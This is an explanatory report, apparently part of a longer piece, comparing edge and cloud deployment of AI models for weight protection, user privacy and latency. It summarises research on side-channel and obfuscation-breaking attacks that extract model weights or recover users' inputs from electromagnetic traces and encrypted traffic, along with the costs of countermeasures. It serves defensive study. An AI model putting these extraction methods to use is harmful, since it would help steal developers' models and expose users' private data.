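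The next month, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness common to a wider group of schemes, which all combine the same few operations: reordering weights, scaling them, changing a small number of them, and adding simple masks. Many also change their secret numbers regularly to stop an attacker from building up information, but each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, combines these views. It produced accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak and by LoRO, which Xiong et al. had presented as slowing a model by a factor of only 1.49.

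Zhou and colleagues also suggest new operations that mix the weights more thoroughly. These reduced the stolen copies' accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve from queries alone. But they tested the new scheme only against the existing version of Collapse, not a version adapted to the scheme, and they don't claim it is secure in general.

These attacks depend on a related public model, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes one that doesn't. In some schemes, the TEE adds random noise to a layer's inputs before sending them to the GPU in a secret order. It then has to subtract the noise's effect from the result. Calculating that effect from scratch would take as much computation as running the layer, so the TEE prepares a small set of noise patterns in advance and mixes them in different proportions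 each time.

The mixtures are always combinations of the same few patterns, even though they look random. An attacker who watches enough exchanges can identify those patterns, filter them out and recover the secret order. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take just over three hours.

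The device's owner can carry out any of these attacks by controlling the software outside the TEE, without a probe. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and proposes another design meant to be both secure and fast. Researchers have broken its predecessors quickly, so a developer with suitable hardware would be safer running the whole model in the TEE, as TZ-LLM does.

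### Tamper detection and shielding

A switch under the lid or a mesh of fine wires around the circuit board can detect when someone opens a device and trigger it to erase its decryption key. This stops casual attempts, and a more determined attacker loses a unit with every mistake. But the sensors need a battery to work while the device is switched off, and an oversensitive sensor might disable a camera that a customer drops. Spare units are also cheap. In the example of the $2 million model, a rival could ruin 100 cameras at $200 each and add only $20,000 to its costs.

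The chip's packaging may offer little protection. Horvath and colleagues note that an attacker can generally reach the silicon in packaging like the Jetson Orin Nano's without the chemical etching that other chips require.

Shielding encloses the electronics in metal or absorbing material to keep radio emissions in, and filters can smooth out changes in the power supply. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, these measures hardly slow the device but are expensive, and they are used mostly by the military and industry. They work best against an attacker who is nearby but can't handle the device. An owner can remove the shield, unless doing so triggers a tamper sensor.

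### An encrypted accelerator that still leaked

AMD-Xilinx sells the design for its DPU, a neural-network accelerator, in encrypted form so that buyers can use it without seeing how it works. In research presented in 2024, Gongye and colleagues attacked the DPU by measuring its electromagnetic emissions, which the encryption does not hide.

Later papers describe the result differently. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) counts it among attacks that recovered models with high accuracy. Brosch and colleagues say the attack revealed the network's architecture, along with weights from its first two layers, but could recover weights only for filters with a single input and output channel. Most filters in real networks have many channels, which the accelerator processes in parallel. The attack therefore exposed the design of a network on a protected commercial product, but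 fell well short of copying a realistic model.

### Splitting a weight into random shares

To protect the weights from a probe, the device has to change the signals themselves. Masking does this by splitting each secret value into random parts, called shares, and calculating with the shares separately. Suppose the weight is 5, the input is 3 and the chip counts from 0 to 255 before starting again at 0. On each run, the chip picks one share at random and chooses the other so that the two add up to 5:

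| Run | First share | Second share | First share × 3 | Second share × 3 | Sum of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 61 | 88 | 183 | 15 |
| 2 | 17 | 244 | 51 | 220 | 15 |
| 3 | 130 | 131 | 134 | 137 | 15 |

In the first run, for example, 200 × 3 is 600, which becomes 88 after the count restarts twice. The two products always add up to 15, the correct answer, but each one changes at random from run to run. An attacker who predicts the signal for a weight of 5 therefore finds no match. The chip keeps the shares apart through the rest of the network and combines them only at the end.

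This takes more computation, because the chip needs two multiplications here instead of one. In later layers, the inputs are also split, so the chip has to multiply each share of the weight by each share of the input. That takes four multiplications with two shares and nine with three. ReLU is also harder to compute, because it depends on whether the total is negative, which can't be determined from either share alone.

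Masking can also be attacked by combining the signals from the moments when the chip handles each share, which is called a higher-order attack. This takes far more traces. If each share's signal has a correlation of 0.05, the combined signal's correlation is very roughly 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. By the $25/\rho^2$ rule, the number of traces needed rises from 10,000 to four million. That would deter many attackers, but BarraCUDA recorded up to 20 million traces.

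Implementation flaws can also undo the protection. Puškáč and colleagues describe a series of masked designs for neural networks. Other researchers broke the last of these using power leakage caused by heat.

### Shuffling and skipping

An approach that adds less overhead is to do the same calculations in a different order each time. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each product appears at a given moment in only one run in 1,000. This cuts the correlation at that moment by a factor of 1,000, so an attacker would need a million times as many traces. An attacker who adds up the signal across all 1,000 moments would need only about 1,000 times as many, which is still a substantial increase.

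The attacker can avoid the penalty by finding out the shuffled order. Early software versions used a standard shuffling method that includes a division at each step. *BlackJack* showed that the power signal from those divisions revealed the order, which made it possible to put the pieces of each trace back in sequence, and proposed shuffling in hardware instead. Puškáč and colleagues offer a fix for existing microcontrollers, which disguises the numbers in the vulnerable step and replaces the division with additions and subtractions. It stopped a correlation attack on a small network running on an ARM processor.

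*ShuffleV* (2025) moves the shuffling into the processor, so the developer doesn't have to rewrite the network's software, but the manufacturer has to build a new chip. Kurian and colleagues consider neuron shuffling unsuitable for GPUs and Google's TPUs because those chips process many neurons at once, leaving no simple sequence to rearrange.

In *MACPruning* (2025), Ding and colleagues tried randomly skipping the calculations for some of an image's less important pixels on each run, which shifts the timing and changes the running totals. The device always processes the important pixels to preserve the model's accuracy.

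Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) showed in *Double Strike* that an attacker can use this distinction to defeat the defence. On an ARM processor, important, unimportant and skipped pixels left patterns of different lengths and shapes in the trace. The researchers cut out the sections for the important pixels, which always came in the same order, and joined them together. Among the first eight weights of each neuron in the input layer, they recovered 96% of the important ones.

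Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues attacked their own implementation of the scheme. They argue that smoothing out the timing would not make the scheme secure, because the model uses its most important weights on every run and those weights therefore leak most consistently.

### Noise, jamming and decoys

A chip can include circuits that switch on and off at random to hide the signal in noise. Doubling the strength of the noise quadruples the number of traces the attacker needs, but it also takes about four times as many noise circuits and four times the power to run them. The attacker can also pick up less of the noise by placing a small probe closer to the calculation and farther from the noise circuits.

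Jamming is meant to stop people listening from a distance. Xiao and colleagues suggest transmitting radio noise to hide a GPU's emissions from their own attack, ModelSpy, but those emissions spread from 5 to 6 GHz, and jamming that whole range would disrupt Wi-Fi. Jamming would also do nothing against an owner, who can disconnect the transmitter.

The other suggestion is to run dummy models alongside the real one so that their signals overlap. An owner can't easily remove the dummies if secure boot protects the software. But if each real calculation comes with a dummy of the same size, the chip does twice the work, and a battery-powered camera has little energy to spare.

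### Protecting chips already on sale

Most of these countermeasures require new hardware or low-level control that an ordinary accelerator doesn't provide. *No TPU Left Behind*, by Kurian and colleagues, describes a countermeasure for Google's existing Edge TPU that changes how the model is trained. The developer trains several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights. On each run, the device chooses a version of each layer at random, so the signal from any one set of weights appears in only some runs.

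The Edge TPU can't skip the versions it doesn't need. For convolutional layers, it runs all of them in random order, then multiplies the unwanted results by zero. This makes the defence slow compared with shuffling:

| Defence | Where it runs | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masking a whole network (earlier work cited by Puškáč and colleagues) | Custom hardware | 3.5 times the delay and 5.9 times the chip area |
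| Protected shuffling (Puškáč and colleagues) | Existing microcontroller | 0.49% to 4% more time than ordinary shuffling, and extra memory |
| Shuffling in the processor (*ShuffleV*) | New processor | 3.9% to 25.8% more time at the recommended setting |
| Several versions of each layer (Kurian and colleagues) | Existing Edge TPU | 2.6 to 5.6 times the running time, and up to 4.3 times the model size |

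The models' accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Kurian and colleagues measured the protection by comparing traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs. The test gives a t-score, and a score above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. With two versions of each layer, the peak score in a small network's second layer fell from 312 to 101. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, which Kurian and colleagues attribute to leakage from the inputs.

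With eight versions, trained to be as different as possible, the scores for most of the second layer fell below 4.5. But that test used only 20,000 traces, and a real leak's score grows with the square root of the number of traces. A leak that scores 4 with 20,000 traces would score about 126 with BarraCUDA's 20 million. A score below 4.5 therefore shows only that a leak is hard to detect in a small sample.

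The most realistic test was on a version of EfficientNet, BarraCUDA's target. Kurian and colleagues protected only the first two layers, using three versions of each. The peak scores fell by 71% and 49%, so an attacker would need roughly 12 and four times as many traces, respectively, to see the same leakage. The model also took 3.2 times as long to run. If extracting the weights became harder in the same proportion, a recording that once took ten days would take between four months and a little over a year. An attacker who bought ten of the same device and ten sets of equipment could record from them all at once and cut that to between two and six weeks.

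## What does each location offer in privacy and latency?

Running a model on a device keeps the user's data away from the developer but gives whoever holds the device physical access to the model. Cloud deployment does the reverse. A device is faster when answers are short or the connection is unreliable, while a data centre can run much larger models and usually finishes long answers sooner.

### Two secrets with two owners

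When a company calls an AI product private, it normally means that the product protects the user's data. The same product may not protect the developer's model. For example, a transcription app that works offline may be an excellent choice for a doctor worried about patient records but a poor one for a developer worried about its weights.

| | Developer's model | User's data |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Stays in the data centre, and customers see only its answers | Goes to the provider, which can ordinarily read it |
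| Edge | Goes to the device's holder | Stays on the device unless the software sends it elsewhere |

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* notes that data held only on users' own devices has no central point for an attacker to target. A thief who breaks into one phone gets only one person's data, but a model extracted from that phone is the same as the one on every other phone.

The owner of an edge device is not always the person whose data it processes. A doorbell camera films visitors, and an employer may own the laptop on which an employee talks to an AI assistant. In those cases, edge deployment keeps the data from the developer but not necessarily from the device's owner.

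### Reading a device's inputs with a probe

Data that never leaves a device can still affect the signals its chip gives off. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek et al., 2025) tests how much an attacker can learn from these signals without knowing the model's weights. The paper's attack, ScaAR, identifies what kind of picture the chip is processing but does not try to reconstruct it. For a medical scan, the kind of picture may be all an attacker wants to know.

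The attacker first records the emissions of a similar device while it processes thousands of labelled pictures, then trains a neural network to link the recordings to the labels. After that, the attacker needs only one recording of the victim's device processing each picture.

When the ZCU104, an AMD-Xilinx FPGA board, ran a network called ResNet18, ScaAR picked the right class out of ten for 92.8% of handwritten digits and 89.4% of small photographs. With the simplest network, it was right for only 45.6% of the digits, still above the 10% expected from guessing. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, it was right for 96.3% of the photographs.

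The Raspberry Pi result is surprising because the paper lists an accuracy of only 72.4% for the type of network the Pi was running, so the emissions would have to reveal the class more reliably than the network's own answer. That is possible, since the chip processes the whole picture, but something unrelated, such as the board's temperature, might also have differed between the recordings of different classes. As a check, Liu and colleagues tried the attack on an untrained network on the FPGA. It failed, which suggests that the leak there came from the network's calculations.

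In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the pictures themselves from electromagnetic traces of Google's Coral Edge TPU, the chip from which TPUXtract had recovered layer designs. They used a generative network to turn the traces into images, and it worked on several network architectures. Meyers, in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, summarises related attacks on FPGAs, which recovered images or sound from a single trace with up to 96% recognition accuracy. A generative network can fill gaps in the signal with plausible detail, so an attacker could rely on its output more to tell that a picture contains a face than to identify the person.

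The input can also leak before it reaches the model. *EMPalm* (2025) describes an attack that recovered images of palm prints and veins from the emissions of nine palm readers, two of them commercial products. Even if a camera's AI chip were perfectly shielded, the wiring from its image sensor could leak in the same way.

### Private conversations on a Raspberry Pi

In October 2026, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues applied similar methods to a language model in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Kraken also targeted, on a Raspberry Pi 5, with a probe under the circuit board directly below the processor.

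The researchers had the model output 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", about 2,400 times each. They turned each trace into a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong the signal is at each frequency over time. An image classifier identified the word correctly 97.2% of the time. Networks that used the raw traces were correct less than 7% of the time.

A real conversation contains many words that the attacker has not practised on, so Alhalawani and colleagues used the model's last layer, which turns a list of numbers into a score for every token. Their attack estimates that list from the trace. Because Llama's weights are public, the attacker can then calculate the scores and find the token with the highest one.

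For words included in the practice recordings, the best version of this attack picked the right token out of 128,256 in the vocabulary 94.3% of the time. For other words, a version tuned for that purpose had the right token among its top 100 guesses 67% of the time, but almost never in its top five. From such guesses, an attacker could often learn the subject of a conversation, but not what anyone had said.

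The team also used the estimated list to reconstruct the user's prompt, and the reconstruction contained the sensitive word 88.7% of the time. But every prompt in the test asked the model to say "hello" followed by that word, so the word also appeared in the model's answer. Reconstructing a long message about someone's symptoms would be much harder.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The board signalled when each calculation began, and the researchers fixed the processor's speed. The model ran on the main processor, whereas many devices use a GPU or AI accelerator that does more calculations at once.

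These attacks limit on-device privacy, but they threaten users' inputs in fewer situations than they threaten the model. The person best placed to attack a device is its owner, who may want the weights but usually already knows their own inputs. To steal someone else's inputs, an attacker has to hide a probe close to the chip while the victim is using the device, which is most plausible with shared or unattended equipment, such as a check-in terminal at a clinic.

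Public weights make such an attacker's job easier, because anyone with a probe can use them to interpret the signal. But a developer who builds on a public model also has less proprietary material that could be stolen.

### Topics visible in encrypted traffic

A cloud user's data has to cross a network. Encryption hides the content but not the size or timing of each message, and language models usually send their answers a few words at a time. The size of an encrypted message is:

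$$\text{size} = \text{length of the text} + \text{a constant}$$

Suppose a model sends the answer "No, it is illegal" in five pieces with lengths of 2, 1, 3, 3 and 8 characters, counting spaces. If each message has a constant 100 bytes of overhead, an eavesdropper sees messages of 102, 101, 103, 103 and 108 bytes. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used message sizes like these to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that several providers have since changed how they send tokens, which makes that attack ineffective.

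In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that grouping tokens together does not always hide the topic. They sent 28 cloud-hosted models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. A classifier learned to recognise the target topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi could record the same data without physical access to the user's device or the data centre.

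McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for 17 of the models, the attack could find 20% of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. In a million conversations, it would find 20 of the 100 about money laundering and flag no others.

However, that projection goes further than the data can support. Even if an eavesdropper had no false alarms among all 11,716 unrelated questions, the true rate could still be about one in 4,000. That rate would produce about 250 false alarms in a million conversations, alongside the 20 correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the figures conservatively. But an eavesdropper who watched the same person for weeks could combine many weak clues.

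The providers' main defence is to add random text of varying length to each message. On one model, this reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The score combines how many target conversations the attack finds with how many of its alarms are correct. McDonald and Bar Or think the defence is probably enough to make the attack impractical for now. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while some other providers declined or did not reply.

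In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, which covers more kinds of leak. They recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. Using only the traffic, a classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the request type, from six options, with 76.7% accuracy. The models ran on the researchers' own server, so the results do not show how well the fixes at commercial services work. They suggest that a service's encrypted traffic can reveal which model it uses, although this is much less than revealing the model's weights.

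### Clouds that lock out their own operators

An ordinary cloud provider can read the whole conversation, whereas an eavesdropper gets only clues. The provider may promise not to keep a copy, but the user cannot check. In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone and is designed to replace that promise with technical limits.

Before sending a request, the phone gets an attestation of the software on Apple's servers. It encrypts the request only for servers whose software matches an entry in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect each logged version. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they delete the user's data after answering. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address from Apple.

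Apple also plans for someone physically breaking into a server. It photographs the components in high resolution during manufacturing, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. To limit what a successful break-in would yield, each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of servers. If there were 10,000 servers and each request were encrypted for 50 of them, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt at most about one request in 200. The system receives no information about which user sent a request, so the attacker couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to that server.

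Spreading requests out like this protects the user but does little to protect the developer's weights. A server that handles one request in 200 still holds the same weights as the others. An attacker needs to compromise only one server, or one group of servers if the model is too big for a single machine.

MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) notes that Apple ran the service only on its own servers until June 2026. Apple then began extending it to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company supplements confidential computing with a ledger of every machine in the service and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers. Those measures should make forged reports like the ones in TEE.fail harder to use, because stealing one supplier's key would not be enough.

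Google's *Private AI Compute* offers something similar for its Gemini models, using Google's own chips. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), it is meant to give users the same privacy they would have if the processing stayed on their phone. NCC Group, a security company that Google hired, spent 100 person-days reviewing the design and selected parts of the system.

These services come much closer to on-device privacy than an ordinary cloud does, but the user still has to trust the chip makers and the people who check the software. Attestation alone also does not hide the size and timing of messages.

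### Where the waiting time goes

The time a user waits for a complete answer has four main parts:

$$T = T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{prompt}} + n \times t_{\text{token}}$$

Latency includes the time messages spend travelling over the network, the wait for free hardware, the time the model takes to process the prompt, and the time it takes to write $n$ tokens at $t_{\text{token}}$ each. A device with one user has almost no network or queueing delay, so nearly all of its latency comes from computing.

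Data centres can reduce computing time with faster chips, but customers share those chips. A GPU can read the weights from memory once and use them to generate the next token for many customers together, which makes each token cheaper. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that larger groups of requests increase a system's total output but can also lengthen queues.

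### The speed limit set by memory

On a device, the slowest part of writing an answer is usually moving the weights. The chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. *RooflineBench* (2026) explains that the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for every token, and its calculating circuits spend much of that time idle. This gives a simple upper limit:

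$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the weights}}$$

A model with three billion weights stored in 4 bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes. A device that reads 50 gigabytes a second can go through the weights about 33 times a second, so it can write at most 33 tokens a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same calculation for a recent phone, and *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) makes it for a powerful Apple computer and a data-centre GPU:

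| Hardware | Memory bandwidth | Model | Size of weights | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small device | 50 GB/s | 3 billion weights | 1.5 GB | 33 tokens/s |
| Recent phone | 77 GB/s | 8 billion weights | 4 GB | 19 tokens/s |
| Computer with an Apple M4 Max | 400 GB/s | 70 billion weights | 38 GB | 11 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 70 billion weights | 38 GB | 88 tokens/s |

Real speeds are lower, by amounts that vary between chips. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with seven or eight billion weights serving one user at a time. An Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre GPU, used about 81% of its memory bandwidth, but the H100 used only 27%. The H100 read the weights so quickly that it spent much of its time waiting for the main processor to start the next task. For a robot or an assistant with a single user, the more expensive chip may therefore bring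 less benefit than its specifications suggest.

Some models partly avoid the limit by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. *EnerInfer* (2026), a study of AI on phones, cites a 47-billion-weight model that generated 11.68 tokens a second. At 4 bits per weight, a phone with a bandwidth of 77 gigabytes a second could generate at most about three tokens a second if it had to read the whole model for each one.

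A phone generates text more slowly when the model doesn't fit in its working memory, because it has to load weights from flash storage, which is much slower. If a phone could read storage at 3 gigabytes a second, even the 1.5-gigabyte model would be limited to two tokens a second. *Lever* (2026) uses a small model in memory to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together, so the phone loads the large model less often.

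Which location is faster often depends on the length of the answer. Suppose a small device writes 33 tokens a second, while a cloud service writes 88, even with a model more than 20 times larger, but adds 0.3 seconds of network and queueing delay. Ignoring the time to process the prompt, the two take equally long to write an answer of about 16 tokens. The device is faster for a one-word classification, but a 200-token explanation takes about 6 seconds on the device and 2.6 seconds in the cloud.

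### Measured delays

In recent measurements, neither location was always faster. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) tested AI models that helped a drone choose where to make an emergency landing. A model on a local computer took 8.6 seconds on average. In the cloud, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took 3.8 seconds and OpenAI's larger GPT-5 took 25.8. The choice of model affected response time far more than the distance to the data centre did.

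*Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) found that a cloud-based mental-health assistant began answering in 2.5 to 3 seconds, sooner than on-device versions. The test did not record the device's hardware, so the size of the difference means little. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) claims a tenfold latency advantage for edge deployment. Its local GPU typically produced the first token in 28 milliseconds, but the 285-millisecond cloud figure was a target rather than a measurement, and the cloud model was almost 50 times larger.

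*A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) ran the same models on different machines. A server GPU generated tokens fastest, but an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from the family of boards that BarraCUDA and Kraken targeted, was faster than a server without a GPU. A small device with the right chip can therefore be a reasonable alternative to a server.

Average latency also leaves out the worst case for a cloud service, which is no answer. A chatbot can ask the user to try again, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 830 metres during a 30-second loss of signal. Even during a normal delay of 0.3 seconds, it travels more than eight metres.

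### A small model at home and a large one in the cloud

Many products use both locations. Apple's phones handle simple requests themselves and send harder ones to Private Cloud Compute. The most demanding go to Google's data centres. The Next Web reports that the rebuilt Siri assistant uses a model with 1.2 trillion weights there.

This arrangement gives the phone's owner access only to the small model, which is usually the less valuable one. It also keeps most requests on the phone, but sensitive ones may still go to the cloud. For example, someone might set a timer on the phone and then ask the cloud model about a worrying diagnosis. The simple functions still work without a connection.

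In a closer form of cooperation, the device drafts the answer and the cloud model corrects it. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a system, which took 12 to 21 seconds to write 128 tokens, while the cloud alone took more than 30. The cloud in that test was slow, at about four tokens a second, so a faster service would gain less. In the usual form of this technique, the cloud model needs the conversation to check the drafts, which gives up much of the privacy.

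### One network in two places

A developer can instead split a single network, running the first layers on the device and the rest in the cloud. The device sends the output of its last layer rather than the original picture or text. That output looks meaningless to a person, but the provider knows the weights that produced it.

The earlier layer with three inputs and two neurons shows how much it can give away. The device sends only the totals, 28 and 42. The provider knows that the neurons' weights are 5, 1, 4 and 2, 6, 3, so it can write:

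$$5x_1 + x_2 + 4x_3 = 28, \qquad 2x_1 + 6x_2 + 3x_3 = 42$$

If each input is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible combinations, and only two fit both equations. These are the true inputs (3, 5 and 2) and one alternative (0, 4 and 6). A third neuron would usually be enough to distinguish them, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons.

Language models have the same weakness. Alhalawani and colleagues trained their prompt-recovery network on about 2.55 million examples, made by running a public model and saving the list of numbers used to produce its next token. In a divided system, the cloud provider would receive such lists from an earlier layer, without the noise of a radio measurement. ReLU and rounding discard some information, so reconstruction may not be perfect, but a divided network should not count as private without further protection.

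The developer also gives up some protection, because the device's owner can try to extract the first layers. These layers are the easiest to attack, although in many image models they are also the least distinctive. A language model divided this way needs a network round trip for every token, so if each trip took 50 milliseconds, it could write no more than 20 tokens a second. It would also stop working whenever the connection failed.

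### The provider's box in the customer's building

A bank or hospital that needs a powerful model but can't send its data off-site might install a sealed server from the developer. Requests travel only across the building's network, and the model keeps working if the internet connection fails. The customer can also monitor or block the server's outgoing traffic.

For the developer, this is a much better protected form of edge deployment. The server can encrypt its memory, check its own software and erase its keys if someone opens the case. But the customer controls the room and has unlimited time to attack the server, including its memory connection. Apple's arrangement with Google is a partial precedent, since Apple alone approves the software that runs in another company's data centre. But Google has a business relationship to protect and thousands of machines under regular inspection,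 so a developer would have less assurance about a single server on a customer's premises.

| Arrangement | What the holder of the hardware can attack | What the provider can see | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on the device, large one in the cloud | The small model | The harder requests | Simple functions continue |
| One network divided between them | The first layers | Numbers from which it may reconstruct the input | The system stops |
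| Sealed server on the customer's premises | The whole model, behind strong protection | Nothing, if the customer blocks outgoing traffic | The system continues |

### Three products compared

The right balance depends on how much the weights are worth, how sensitive the data is and how long the user can wait. It therefore differs for a home camera, a driver-assistance system and a frontier language model (one of the most capable available).

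| | Camera with a public model and a private adapter | Driver-assistance system | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if someone extracts the model at the edge | Small, because only the adapter is secret | Large, because every car of that type has the same weights | Very large |
| Privacy gain from the edge | High, because video stays at home | Moderate, because cars record streets and journeys | High, but attested clouds offer part of it |
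| Delay the product can accept | A second or more | A small fraction of a second | A few seconds |
| Needs to work offline | Preferably | Always | Rarely |
| Most suitable location | Edge | Edge | Cloud |

The camera's developer has little reason to require cloud hosting. An attacker can legally download most of the model, and the adapter is still laborious to extract with a probe and may not be worth the effort. Streaming video to a data centre at two megabits a second would use more than 21 gigabytes a day and give the provider a record of the household. If the camera trains its adapter on the residents' faces, the adapter becomes part of their data, and they have more reason than the developer to want it encrypted.

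For driver assistance, a fast and dependable response matters more than the other criteria, so the model has to run in the car. A rival can buy the car and remove the computer, and the developer has to accept that risk and make extraction as difficult as possible. The developer can still use the cloud for tasks that can wait, such as planning a route. If the car also uploads recordings to improve the model, the driver loses some of the privacy that edge deployment would otherwise provide.

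A frontier model doesn't fit on an ordinary device. At 4 bits per weight, 1.2 trillion weights take up 600 gigabytes. Even a phone with enough memory to hold them would take almost eight seconds to read them all once, which it would have to do for each token if the model used every weight. The developer also has the most to lose if a frontier model's weights are extracted. Users who want privacy can choose an attested service or keep sensitive questions on a smaller local model. If a government department can accept neither, the developer has to decide whether the contract is worth the risk of putting its most valuable weights in a building it doesn't control.
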